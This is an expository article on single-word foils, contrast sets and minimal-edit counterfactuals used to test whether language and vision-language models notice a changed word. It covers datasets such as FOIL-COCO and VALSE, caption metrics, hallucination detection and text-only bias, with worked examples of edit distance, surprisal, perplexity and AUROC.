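# Single-Word Foils and Minimal-Edit Counterfactuals: Testing Whether Language Models Notice a Changed Word

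## Single-word edits, foils and counterfactuals: the basic terms

Replacing "remote" with "toy" changes the meaning of the caption "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand". Researchers use pairs of captions like these to test whether an AI model takes account of a particular word. They change only that word and compare the model's responses to the two versions. The model may be a language model, which processes text, or a vision-language model, which also processes images. The remote/toy example comes from *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023), a dataset of edited captions with generated images.

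Suppose a photograph shows the child holding a remote control, and a vision-language model has to judge each caption. If it accepts both, the word "toy" did not affect its verdict when it should have. If it accepts the true caption and rejects the other, its verdict does depend on the word, but this is still weak evidence that the model compared the word with the picture. A model that only has to pick the better of two captions will be right half the time by guessing, and one that ignores the photograph may favour "remote" because of the surrounding words. Running the same test without the image helps rule this out. Many models return a score instead of a verdict, and almost any change to the input moves a score a little, so the test should check which caption scores higher. Even a clear preference for the true caption does not show that the model could point to the wrong word or explain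 what was wrong with it.

A larger collection of pairs reduces the role of luck, but it still has only what *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model behaves incorrectly somewhere near the test item, but a success cannot confirm that it behaves correctly on every nearby variation, because nobody can write and label them all.

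### Names for a changed text

A *minimal edit* changes only one word or short phrase in a text. A *replace edit* replaces a word with a new one. A *swap edit* exchanges two words already in the sentence, as when "a man shouts at a woman" becomes "a woman shouts at a man".

A *foil* is a minimally edited sentence that is no longer true of the image, document or situation it accompanies. The term comes from *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017), which made captions false by replacing one noun. The paper calls the original noun the *target word* and its replacement the *foil word*; in the opening pair these are "remote" and "toy". Whether a sentence is a foil depends on what it accompanies. Beside a photograph of a child with a teddy bear, the "toy" caption is true and the "remote" caption is false, while beside a photograph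 of a child with a plastic toy remote, both are arguably true.

The toy remote shows why researchers have to check their foils. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for vision-language models, counts a foil as *valid* if it differs minimally from the caption, it does not describe the image accurately, and independent judges agree that the caption fits the image and the foil does not.

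A *hard negative* is a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, make theirs by replacing a single object, attribute or relation, so that a "dark brown sofa" becomes a "dark brown chair". They credit the method to Shekhar and colleagues, and hard negatives made this way are the same thing as foils. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) uses the term more loosely, instructing a caption-writing model to produce hard negatives that change "at least one" important visual detail, which allows several words to differ.

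The word "negative" comes from training, where a model learns to score matching image-caption pairs higher than mismatched ones. Hard negatives are therefore used for training as well as testing, which makes test results harder to interpret. Models trained on hard negatives improve on test items built by the same rules, but *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that these gains often don't carry over to hard negatives with a slightly different structure.

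Gardner and colleagues' *contrast set* is a group of small edits to one test item, most of which change the item's correct answer. Formally, let $x$ be the item, $d$ a measure of distance between inputs, and $\epsilon$ a small threshold. A contrast set is any sample of inputs $x'$ with $d(x,x')<\epsilon$, each with its own correct answer $y'$. A model passes only if it answers every member correctly. In practice, the researchers left $d$ to experts' judgment of what counts as similar. One edit changes "two" to "three" in a caption about a pair of chow dogs. Another replaces "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's selection, which reverses the order of two events.

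Linguists have long worked with *minimal pairs*, which look similar to a foil and its original but test grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines a minimal pair as one grammatical string and one that contains a single error. A foil and its original should both be good English but differ in whether they are true.

A *counterfactual*, applied to a text, is a minimally edited version made to change either the correct label or a model's output. An edit can change one without changing the other. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. One reviser changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8, which changed the review's correct label regardless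 of any model's output. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, start from a model's decision and define a counterfactual as the closest text to which the model gives a chosen different label. The edit then explains the decision by identifying words it depended on, which may be irrelevant to the correct label. For example, if a classifier switched from "negative" to "positive" when "horror" became "romantic" in an otherwise hostile review, the correct label would stay the same, and the edit would show that the classifier's output depended on genre.

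Most of these terms differ in whether the edit changes the correct answer and whether it is meant to test a model or to explain one of the model's decisions.

| Kind of edit | Does the correct answer change? | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Foil | Yes, from true to false | Testing |
| Contrast set | Yes, for most members | Testing |
| Hard negative | Yes, the caption becomes wrong | Testing or training |
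| Counterfactual made for a new correct label | Yes | Testing or training |
| Counterfactual made for a new model output | Not necessarily | Explaining a decision |
| Meaning-preserving edit | No | Testing invariance |
| Adversarial example | No, although the model's output does | Exposing an error |

*Invariance* means giving the same output after a change that preserves the meaning or the correct answer. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to break invariance. Gardner and colleagues call it almost the methodological opposite of a contrast set. According to Wang and colleagues, a counterfactual differs from an adversarial example because it should ideally change a human reader's answer as well as the model's.

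### The causal sense of "counterfactual"

In the study of causation, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some event had been different. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can rewrite short stories counterfactually, describes three steps. The writer infers the background circumstances from what actually happened, imagines an intervention that changes one event, and works out what follows, holding fixed everything that the event did not cause.

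Their introductory example is the assassination of President Kennedy. The causal question is what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald had not fired. Given that Oswald shot Kennedy and acted alone, Kennedy would have survived the day. A similar-sounding question is what happened if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, given that Kennedy died. The answer is that someone else shot him. Answering the causal question means keeping the background and revising the death, whereas answering the second means keeping the death as a known fact and revising the background to fit it.

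A story from the same test shows how a minimal edit can differ from a causal one. Timmy's coach cancels soccer practice because rain has made the field too wet. Replacing only "soccer" with "badminton" is a valid minimal edit, and it leaves the practice cancelled. In the causal answer, practice goes ahead because badminton courts are indoors. In another story, the two kinds of edit nearly coincide. A professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. The clouds would still have come if he had played music, so only the music should change, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly made the sky clear too.

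Three flagship models from spring 2026 (GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) averaged 53.94% on these rewriting tasks. This score is little help in judging whether the models notice a changed word. Gemini plainly took the music into account but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Edit distance

Word-level *Levenshtein distance*, the usual measure of an edit's size, is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The remote and toy captions are at distance 1. The man/woman swap is at distance 2 because it takes two substitutions, even though it adds no new word to the sentence.

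A program computes the distance by solving the problem for short opening stretches of the two texts and building up. It keeps the results in a grid, with the words of the original text down the side and those of the edited text along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the original up to that row and the edited text up to that column. The first row and first column simply count words, since turning an empty text into two words takes two insertions. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (deleting a word), the cell to the left plus 1 (inserting a word), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the row's word and the column's word differ (substituting) or plus 0 if they match. For "no animals shown" and "animals shown" the values are:

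| | (start) | animals | shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **no** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **animals** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **shown** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 1: delete "no" and keep the rest.

Parcalabescu and colleagues test whether models register existence with pairs such as "There are no animals shown" and "There are animals shown", which contradict each other but differ only in the word "no". Replacing "sofa" with "couch" is also an edit of distance 1, but it barely changes the meaning. Edit distance measures how much the wording changes, not how much the meaning does. Even an edit that alters the meaning may not produce a foil. Changing "a dog on a bench" to "an animal on a bench" makes the caption vaguer, but it remains true of any photograph that fits the original.

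### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

Most language models assign a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes extremely small as the sentence gets longer, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

The *surprisal* of a word $w_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

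$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1}).$$

A word with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and less probable words have higher surprisal. As an invented example, if a model gives "toy" a probability of 1/16 after "A small child lounges with a", and "remote" 1/64, their surprisals are 4 and 6 bits, using base-2 logarithms. When the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026). High surprisal doesn't imply that the model feels surprised or that the word is false. In this example, "toy" has the lower surprisal even if the child is holding a remote.

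The definition uses only the preceding words, so "in his hand" doesn't affect the surprisal of "remote". *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) includes a method that also takes the later words into account. The researchers show the model the sentence with a gap in place of the word, followed by the complete sentence. They measure the word's surprisal in the complete sentence, when the model has already seen the context on both sides.

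*Perplexity* measures how predictable a whole text is to a model, with lower values for more predictable texts. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, calculated with natural logarithms. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate it in the *n gram language models* chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, using a language that has only the words red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue", as if it were choosing among three equal options at every step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text.

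Perplexity is not very sensitive to one-word changes because it averages over the whole sentence. If "remote" is a quarter as probable as "toy", as in the invented numbers above, and the other nine words in the opening caption keep their probabilities, the caption's perplexity rises by only about 15%. Researchers mostly use perplexity to check that an edited sentence still reads naturally, and surprisal to examine the changed word.

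### Types of model and the responses they give

A *masked language model* fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, such a model might fill the blank in "There is a ___ moment" with "terrible" or "dismal" when the aim is to make the sentence negative. Masked models are therefore a convenient source of replacement words for foils and counterfactuals.

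A *dual encoder*, of which CLIP is the best-known example, turns an image and a text into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the photograph has the vector (4, 3), the "remote" caption (3, 4) and the "toy" caption (0, 5), the similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.6, and the true caption wins. Gandhi and colleagues rank captions by similarity in this way, and apply the same procedure to Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a large recent model that also outputs vectors. The method needs no question in words. Its drawback is that a single number per caption gives no indication of which word caused a mismatch.

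A *generative vision-language model* takes images as input and answers in text, so a tester can ask it whether a caption fits an image. A more detailed prompt in *FINEMATCH* (2024) asks the model to list every phrase that conflicts with the image, label each as concerning an entity, attribute, relation or number, and correct it. A text answer is more informative than a score, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may have misread the image or mishandled the instructions.

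*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows, *contradiction* if it conflicts with the premise, and *neutral* if it does neither. In one example from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children, and the hypothesis "The lady has three children" contradicts it. Changing "three" to "many" changes the label to entailment. The task provides material for one-word tests in text alone, and models trained on it also help to build tests with images. Parcalabescu and colleagues used such models to discard candidate foils that followed from the original caption, as happens when "animal" replaces "dog".

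## Detecting, locating and correcting the wrong word in a caption

Someone who notices that a caption is wrong can usually point to the wrong word and suggest a better one. A model may do one of these without the others, so Shekhar and colleagues tested them as three separate tasks. Their dataset, FOIL-COCO, is built from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with object labels and at least five human-written captions.

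### Constructing FOIL-COCO

A program made the foils in four steps:

1. **Pairing words.** MS-COCO sorts 91 kinds of object into 11 groups, such as animals and vehicles. The researchers kept the 73 kinds with one-word names and paired each with the others in its group, so "bicycle" could become "motorcycle" but not "dog". This gave 472 pairs, counting each direction separately.
2. **Separating training from testing.** They used 256 pairs to make training captions and the other 216 to make test captions. A model therefore couldn't pass the test by memorising which word tends to replace which, although nearly all the individual words occurred in both parts.
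3. **Choosing replacements.** They replaced a word only if more than one caption for the image used it, which suggests that the object is prominent. The new word had to name something absent from the image's labels. About 1.1 million candidate test captions met these conditions.
4. **Keeping the hardest foils.** Neuraltalk, a captioning model trained on the original captions, estimated how probable each candidate was for its image. The researchers kept the most probable ones. This left 99,480 pairs of true caption and foil for testing and 197,788 for training.

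### The three tasks in 2017

For *detection*, a model receives an image and one caption and decides whether the caption is correct. Half the test captions are foils. For *location*, it receives a caption known to be a foil and picks the wrong word from either the nouns or all the content words. For *correction*, it is also told which word is wrong and chooses a replacement from the list of target words.

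The researchers tested two models that answer questions about images (LSTM + norm I and HieCoAtt) and a captioning model (IC-Wang). They trained the question-answering models only on detection. To locate an error with these models, they hid parts of the caption and measured how far the models' answers shifted, assuming that hiding the wrong word would shift them most. For comparison, they trained two simple detectors, one without access to the image.

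Volunteers judged 984 of the image-caption pairs, three people to a pair, and marked the error if they thought there was one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Majority" counts an item as correct if at least two of the three people were right, and "unanimity" only if all three were.

| | Detection, all captions | Detection, true captions | Detection, foils | Location, nouns only | Location, all content words | Correction |
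|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.00 | – | – | 23.25 | 15.87 | 1.38 |
| Text only | 55.62 | 86.20 | 25.04 | – | – | – |
| Simple image and text model | 61.07 | 89.16 | 32.98 | – | – | – |
| IC-Wang | 42.21 | 38.98 | 45.44 | 27.59 | 23.32 | 22.16 |
| LSTM + norm I | 63.26 | 92.02 | 34.51 | 26.32 | 24.25 | 4.70 |
| HieCoAtt | 64.14 | 91.89 | 36.38 | 38.79 | 33.69 | 4.21 |
| Humans, majority | 92.89 | 91.24 | 94.52 | – | 97.00 | – |
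| Humans, unanimity | 76.32 | 73.73 | 78.90 | – | 73.60 | – |

HieCoAtt, the best detector, was right on 64% of captions overall but on only 36% of foils, and it labelled most captions correct whether or not they were. The human majority was right on about 93% of captions and 95% of foils. People located the wrong word in 97% of foils, but this figure counts only foils they had already recognised as wrong, and nobody asked them to correct the word.

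The text-only model did little better than guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that the wording contained few clues, though they tried only one such model. IC-Wang was the worst at detection, scoring below chance, but by far the best at correction. The researchers attribute this to its design, which generates words instead of classifying captions.

Results for individual word pairs show an even larger gap between detection and location. When "giraffe" replaced "zebra", LSTM + norm I recognised the caption as wrong only 0.43% of the time, but given a caption known to be wrong, it located "giraffe" 89% of the time. The model detected the foil only if its estimate crossed the threshold between "correct" and "wrong", whereas it could locate "giraffe" as long as hiding that word shifted the estimate more than hiding any other word.

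Some of the human errors came from the dataset. All three judges rejected a true caption that misspelled "brown" as "drown". They also accepted a foil about "blue and banana" birds, which the program had created by treating the colour "orange" as a fruit.

### What made foils harder

Shekhar and colleagues used regression to find which properties predicted the two question-answering models' mistakes. Both models failed more often when the foil word was close in meaning to the target word, as "cat" is to "dog". They also failed more often when either word was common in the captions, perhaps because they tended to predict that frequently mentioned objects were present. Longer captions reliably made foils harder for HieCoAtt, but the effect was less clear for LSTM + norm I. The position of the foil word made no difference.

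The task became much easier once a system checked directly for the objects a caption mentioned. *CAPTION* (Ferreira, Meneghetti and Santos, 2020) combines an off-the-shelf object detector with a program that extracts nouns from text. If a caption mentions a pizza and the detector finds a cake but no pizza, the system rejects the caption and proposes "cake", because both are food. If it finds no substitute of the same general kind, it accepts the caption.

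This method classified 76.3% of captions correctly and found the wrong word in 71.7% of foils. The 90.1% reported for correction must cover only the captions it flagged, because it proposed no correction for the others. Phrase Critic, a 2018 system that also checks parts of a caption against the image, scored 87.0% on detection, 73.7% on location and 49.6% on correction.

The object detector suits FOIL-COCO because every foil names a kind of object that, according to the labels, is missing from the image. Ferreira and colleagues point out that their system would accept "a man riding a bicycle" if the man was on a motorcycle and somebody else had a bicycle. FOIL-COCO's third construction step excludes foils like this. A high score on the dataset therefore shows that a system can check whether an object is present, but not whether it can tell who is doing what with it.

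### Four ways to score the same answers

A model that nearly always answers "correct" can look poor or perfect depending on the measure. Suppose a model scores how well a caption fits an image from 0 to 100, and answers "correct" if the score is above 50. These are invented scores for four photographs, each with a true caption and a foil:

| Photograph | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 86 |
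| B | 88 | 79 |
| C | 74 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 45 |

The model answers "correct" for seven of the eight captions. Its *overall accuracy* is 5/8, or 62.5%, because it accepts all four true captions and rejects one foil. Its *accuracy on foils* is 1/4, or 25%. Its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of photographs for which the true caption scores higher than its foil, is 4/4, or 100%.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares every true caption with every foil, including those for other photographs. If $s_i$ is the score of the true caption for photograph $i$, $f_i$ the score of its foil and $n$ the number of photographs, then, leaving ties aside,

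$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[s_i>f_i],\qquad \text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[s_i>f_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here the true caption wins 11 of the 16 comparisons, so AUROC is about 0.69. A model that gave every caption a score of 90 would have 50% overall accuracy and 0% on foils. With ties counted as half, it would have 50% pairwise accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5.

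Accuracy depends on the threshold between "correct" and "wrong", but AUROC doesn't. If the threshold moved from 50 to 87, the same model would reject all four foils and two of the true captions. Its accuracy on foils would rise to 100% and its overall accuracy to 75%. Accuracy on foils therefore means little without accuracy on true captions.

Ranking two captions is easier than judging one because both are scored against the same image and share nearly all their words, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. In the example, photograph A's foil scores higher than photograph C's true caption. No single threshold can classify both correctly, but ranking is unaffected because it only compares captions of the same photograph. A model choosing between two captions is also helped by the guarantee that one of them is wrong.

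*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) compares judging statements about an image separately with choosing among them. Each item has an image and three statements, only one of them true. When a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, judged the statements separately, it gave partly wrong answers on 25.7% of items. When it saw all three together and had to choose one, the figure fell to 14.2%. Some of this improvement comes from the requirement to choose one statement, since random guessing gets a whole item right one time in three under that requirement and one time in eight when the statements are judged separately.

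### Foils as a test of caption metrics

Developers of captioning models use automatic metrics to grade captions, and foils have become a standard test of those metrics. Many older metrics compare a caption with human-written *reference captions* for the same image. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that the caption shares with the references. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric of the same name that compares the caption directly with the image. The score is the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors for the caption and the image, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to 0.

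Hessel and colleagues tested metrics on FOIL-COCO by pairing one true caption with one foil for each of about 32,000 test images and measuring pairwise accuracy. CLIPScore reached 87.2% without references, while BLEU reached 66.5% with one reference and 82.6% with four. Choosing the longer caption scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing. CLIPScore's result isn't comparable with HieCoAtt's 64%, because HieCoAtt was tested on one caption at a time.

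A metric that compares captions with references can also favour the true caption by matching words, without using the image. According to *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022), the original word appears in a randomly chosen reference about 67% of the time, and in at least one of four references about 87% of the time. FOIL-COCO makes this overlap likely because its program replaced only words that several captions shared.

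The best metrics now make almost no mistakes on this test. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) adapted a vision-language model to predict human ratings of captions. The model scored 98.7% without reference captions and 99.2% with four. Its ratings still differ from those of people. On another dataset, its correlation with expert ratings was about 0.6 without references, where 1 means the same ranking.

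A newer dataset, nocaps-FOIL, applies the same noun replacement to images with a wider range of objects. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that its metric was about as accurate on this dataset as other recent metrics of its type, but had a clearer advantage in AUROC, which measures how well a metric's scores separate true captions from foils.

### Detecting real errors in newer models' captions

Foils are artificial errors, but captioning models also make errors of their own, called *hallucinations*, which are details that the image doesn't support. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by ten vision-language models. The rest were prompts given to five image generators, paired with the resulting images. Human annotators marked each sentence as correct or incorrect and left unclear cases out of the evaluation. About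 16,800 sentences were incorrect.

The researchers then used vision-language models as detectors, giving each one an image and a single sentence to score from 0 to 100. The sentences have no corrected versions, so pairwise accuracy doesn't apply, and the researchers reported AUROC for each captioning model instead. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, 0.798, followed by GPT-5 with 0.779. TripletCLIP, a dual encoder trained to notice small differences between captions, averaged 0.520, barely above chance.

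These errors are much harder to detect than foils. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.734 on them but reached 0.946 on a set of 5,000 sentences with rule-based noun replacements. The difficulty also depended on which model wrote the caption. GPT-5 scored 0.854 on sentences by ShareGPT, an older captioning model that made errors in about 27% of its sentences. On sentences by Gemini 3 Pro, which made errors in about 8%, GPT-5 scored 0.604, and no detector scored above 0.622. Most of the mistakes that a strong captioning model still makes are subtle.

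Faulty labels may account for part of the low scores. Saito and colleagues checked 539 sentences and found that 97% of the labels were correct. Where only 8% of sentences are wrong, a few mistaken labels can make up a noticeable share of the sentences labeled wrong.

Detectors also tended to give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether the sentences were true or false. The detectors received each sentence alone, with no direct information about its position. The researchers suggest this may be because opening sentences tend to be general descriptions of a kind common in training data.

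### Locating errors

In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), Gomes, Martins and Zerva use CLIPScore to locate a wrong word. Their method resembles the 2017 method of hiding words. If a caption mentions a toy but the photograph shows a remote control, hiding "toy" should make the caption fit the image better. A program repeatedly hides random words and parts of the image, then gives each word the average change in CLIPScore over the trials that hid it. A rise suggests that the word is wrong.

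The program uses captions with known errors to set a threshold for flagging words, so that with high probability the share of false alarms among the flagged words stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only if new captions are similar enough to those used to set the threshold.

Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark the wrong part. They counted a marked phrase as correct if the words it shared with the human annotation made up at least 30% of all the words in either. For a one-word error, a three-word phrase that included the wrong word would pass, but a four-word phrase would fail. Llama 4 did best of the models they tried, averaging 24.2%. They did not report this test for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, the models that were best at detecting errors.

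Longer captions make the task even harder. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 images, divided equally among screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which average more than 200 words. Annotators corrected only the factual errors, so comparing the two versions shows exactly which tokens were wrong.

A model in this test has to copy the caption and put tags around the errors. *Precision* is the share of tagged tokens that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong tokens that the model tags. Their harmonic mean, *F1*, is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a caption has one wrong token and the model tags four tokens, including the wrong one, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4.

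The researchers also made a version with artificial errors. One language model inserted errors into the corrected captions, and another tried to find them without seeing the image. The researchers removed the errors it found and repeated the process, leaving errors that were hard to detect from the text alone.

| Model | F1, real errors | F1, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
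| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Even after this filtering, inserted errors were far easier to locate than real ones. A good score on foils can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would find mistakes in an ordinary AI-written caption. The inserted errors were still useful for comparing models, because models ranked in a similar order on both versions (rank correlation of 0.856 for F1).

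Some low scores may reflect difficulty with the format. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 on inserted errors, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.58. A gap this large seems unlikely to come from vision alone. The low scores on real errors also come from models from early 2026 or before, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Grading a correction

In FOIL-COCO, each correction has a known right answer, the word that the program replaced. Real errors may have several acceptable repairs, or the best repair may be to delete a phrase. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) therefore grades whole corrected captions, using metrics that detect mentioned objects that are not in the image, measures of similarity to the image and to reference captions, and human evaluation of a sample. One similarity measure, CLIPScore, scored the foil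 at least as high as the true caption in about 13% of FOIL-COCO pairs, so it could also fail to give a caption a higher score after a successful one-word correction.

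## Generating foils automatically without leaving clues in the text

A program can turn existing captions into millions of candidate foils, but a candidate is useful only if it is false of its image and its wording alone does not reveal that it is the foil. If the candidate is true, a model loses marks for correctly accepting it. A model can also reject a foil without using the image if the wording gives it away.

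It is hard to make a caption false while keeping it natural. Replacing "sofa" with "cloud" almost guarantees a false caption but makes an odd sentence, and replacing it with "couch" makes a natural sentence that is still true.

### How automatic foils go wrong

A program that changes one word in a caption can produce a foil that is still true. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caption about a man and a child on a sofa, which may well stay true if "child" is changed to "girl". Changing a plural to a singular causes a similar problem, since a vase that holds some flowers also holds a flower. In FOIL-COCO, all three human judges accepted a foil that put a cat next to "an opened keyboard". The cat was lying next to an open laptop, which has a keyboard. Such cases are fairly rare in that dataset. When Parcalabescu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of its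 pairs, at least two of three people judged only the original caption accurate in 94.3% of them.

Giveaway wording is a more widespread problem. CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, three tests of whether models understand how words combine, contain implausible foils such as "Olives and grape inside a plate", "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras". Parcalabescu and colleagues call this *plausibility bias*. They distinguish it from *distributional bias*, which arises when certain words appear more often in foils than in true captions.

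Distributional bias can give away a foil that reads well. Suppose a program only swaps "ball" and "frisbee", and turns "frisbee" into "ball" three times as often as the reverse. "Ball" then appears in 75% of the foils but only 25% of the true captions. A model that rejects every caption with "ball" and accepts every caption with "frisbee" is right 75% of the time.

Researchers look for clues with a *blind baseline*, a model that receives only the text. Some blind baselines are trained on captions labelled as true or foil. Others need no labelled examples and instead use a language model to estimate how probable each caption in a pair is, then choose the more probable one.

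### Clues in FOIL-COCO

Shekhar and colleagues' blind baseline was right on only 55.6% of captions, which suggested that FOIL-COCO contained few clues. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) then trained their own text-only classifiers. An LSTM, which reads the words in order and is the type of network Shekhar and colleagues had used in 2017, reached 85.1%. A *bag of words*, which records only which words a caption contains, did even better.

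Parcalabescu and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to compare the two captions in each pair from a sample of FOIL-COCO. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, did the same with the larger LLaMA 2 and with a small model trained only on captions.

| Blind model | Training text | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2017) | FOIL-COCO captions with labels | Judge one caption | 55.6% |
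| LSTM (2018) | FOIL-COCO captions with labels | Judge one caption | 85.1% |
| Bag of words (2018) | FOIL-COCO captions with labels | Judge one caption | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 | General text | Choose from a pair | 80.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | General text | Choose from a pair | 85.3% |
| Caption model | Web captions, then MS-COCO captions | Choose from a pair | 90.9% |

GPT-2 had an easier task than the classifiers because it only had to compare two captions, one of which was always false. It was not trained on labelled foils, so its success mainly reflects the foils' tendency to be less likely English. The bag-of-words model, by contrast, could learn which words usually mark a foil.

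Two LSTMs, both trained to judge single captions, scored 55.6% and 85.1%, so the difference in task doesn't explain the gap. Neither paper identifies the cause. The data may have differed, since Madhyastha and colleagues list about 153,000 training foils and the 2017 paper lists about 198,000. The earlier network may also have learned badly, as it accepted most captions. A high score from a blind baseline proves that clues exist, but a score near chance doesn't rule them out. According to Madhyastha and colleagues, the creators of FOIL-COCO acknowledged the bias and were working on a fix.

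The clue was usually the changed word itself. In 96.56% of test cases, the foil word was the one that most influenced the bag-of-words classifier. Using different word pairs for training and testing didn't prevent this, because a classifier could still learn that "ball" is often a foil word, whichever word it replaced.

Parcalabescu and colleagues measured this kind of imbalance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $f(w)$ be the share of foils in which $w$ is the foil word, $c(w)$ the share of true captions in which it is the target word, and $m(w)$ the average of the two. Then

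$$\mathrm{JS}(f,c)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_w f(w)\log_2\frac{f(w)}{m(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w c(w)\log_2\frac{c(w)}{m(w)}}.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. The ball and frisbee example and the FOIL-COCO sample both give 0.43.

On the same sample of pairs, CLIP scored 88.8% with access to the images, slightly below the best blind model. CLIPScore's 87.2% on FOIL-COCO is therefore weak evidence that it compared the changed word with the image.

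### Blind models and CLIP on other tests

Hsieh and colleagues tried two blind models on ten tasks from CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each chose the caption it scored highest. Vera beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. On ARO's attribute task, for example, it scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. The exception was VL-CheckList's object task, where Vera scored 82.5% and the best CLIP model 87.9%.

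Making foils more plausible can create the opposite problem. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the true caption is "people are posing in a kitchen" and the foil says they are "cooking". People cook in kitchens more often than they pose there, so the patterns a model has learned from language favour the foil.

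This affects models that see the image too. A generative vision-language model can score a caption $t$ by the probability $P(t\mid i)$ of producing it from image $i$, but this probability also depends on how common the caption is. Lin and colleagues correct for that by calculating

$$\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}},$$

where $P(t)$ is the caption's probability without a particular image, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. They estimate $P(t)$ by averaging over many images, or over images of random noise. Suppose the relative probabilities are 3 for "cooking" and 2 for "posing" without the photograph, and 9 and 8 with it. The uncorrected score favours "cooking". With $\alpha=1$ the scores become 3 and 4, and "posing" wins because the photograph raised its probability more.

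A fair set of foils therefore has to be about as plausible as the true captions, neither less nor more.

### VALSE's rules and filters

Parcalabescu and colleagues wrote a separate replacement rule for each kind of word in VALSE. For existence, the program adds or removes "no". Half the true captions contain "no" and half do not, so a model cannot identify foils by that word. For plurals, the program changes "some flowers" to "exactly one flower", which avoids the vase problem. "Exactly one" could become a sign of a foil, so the program also inserts such phrases into true captions.

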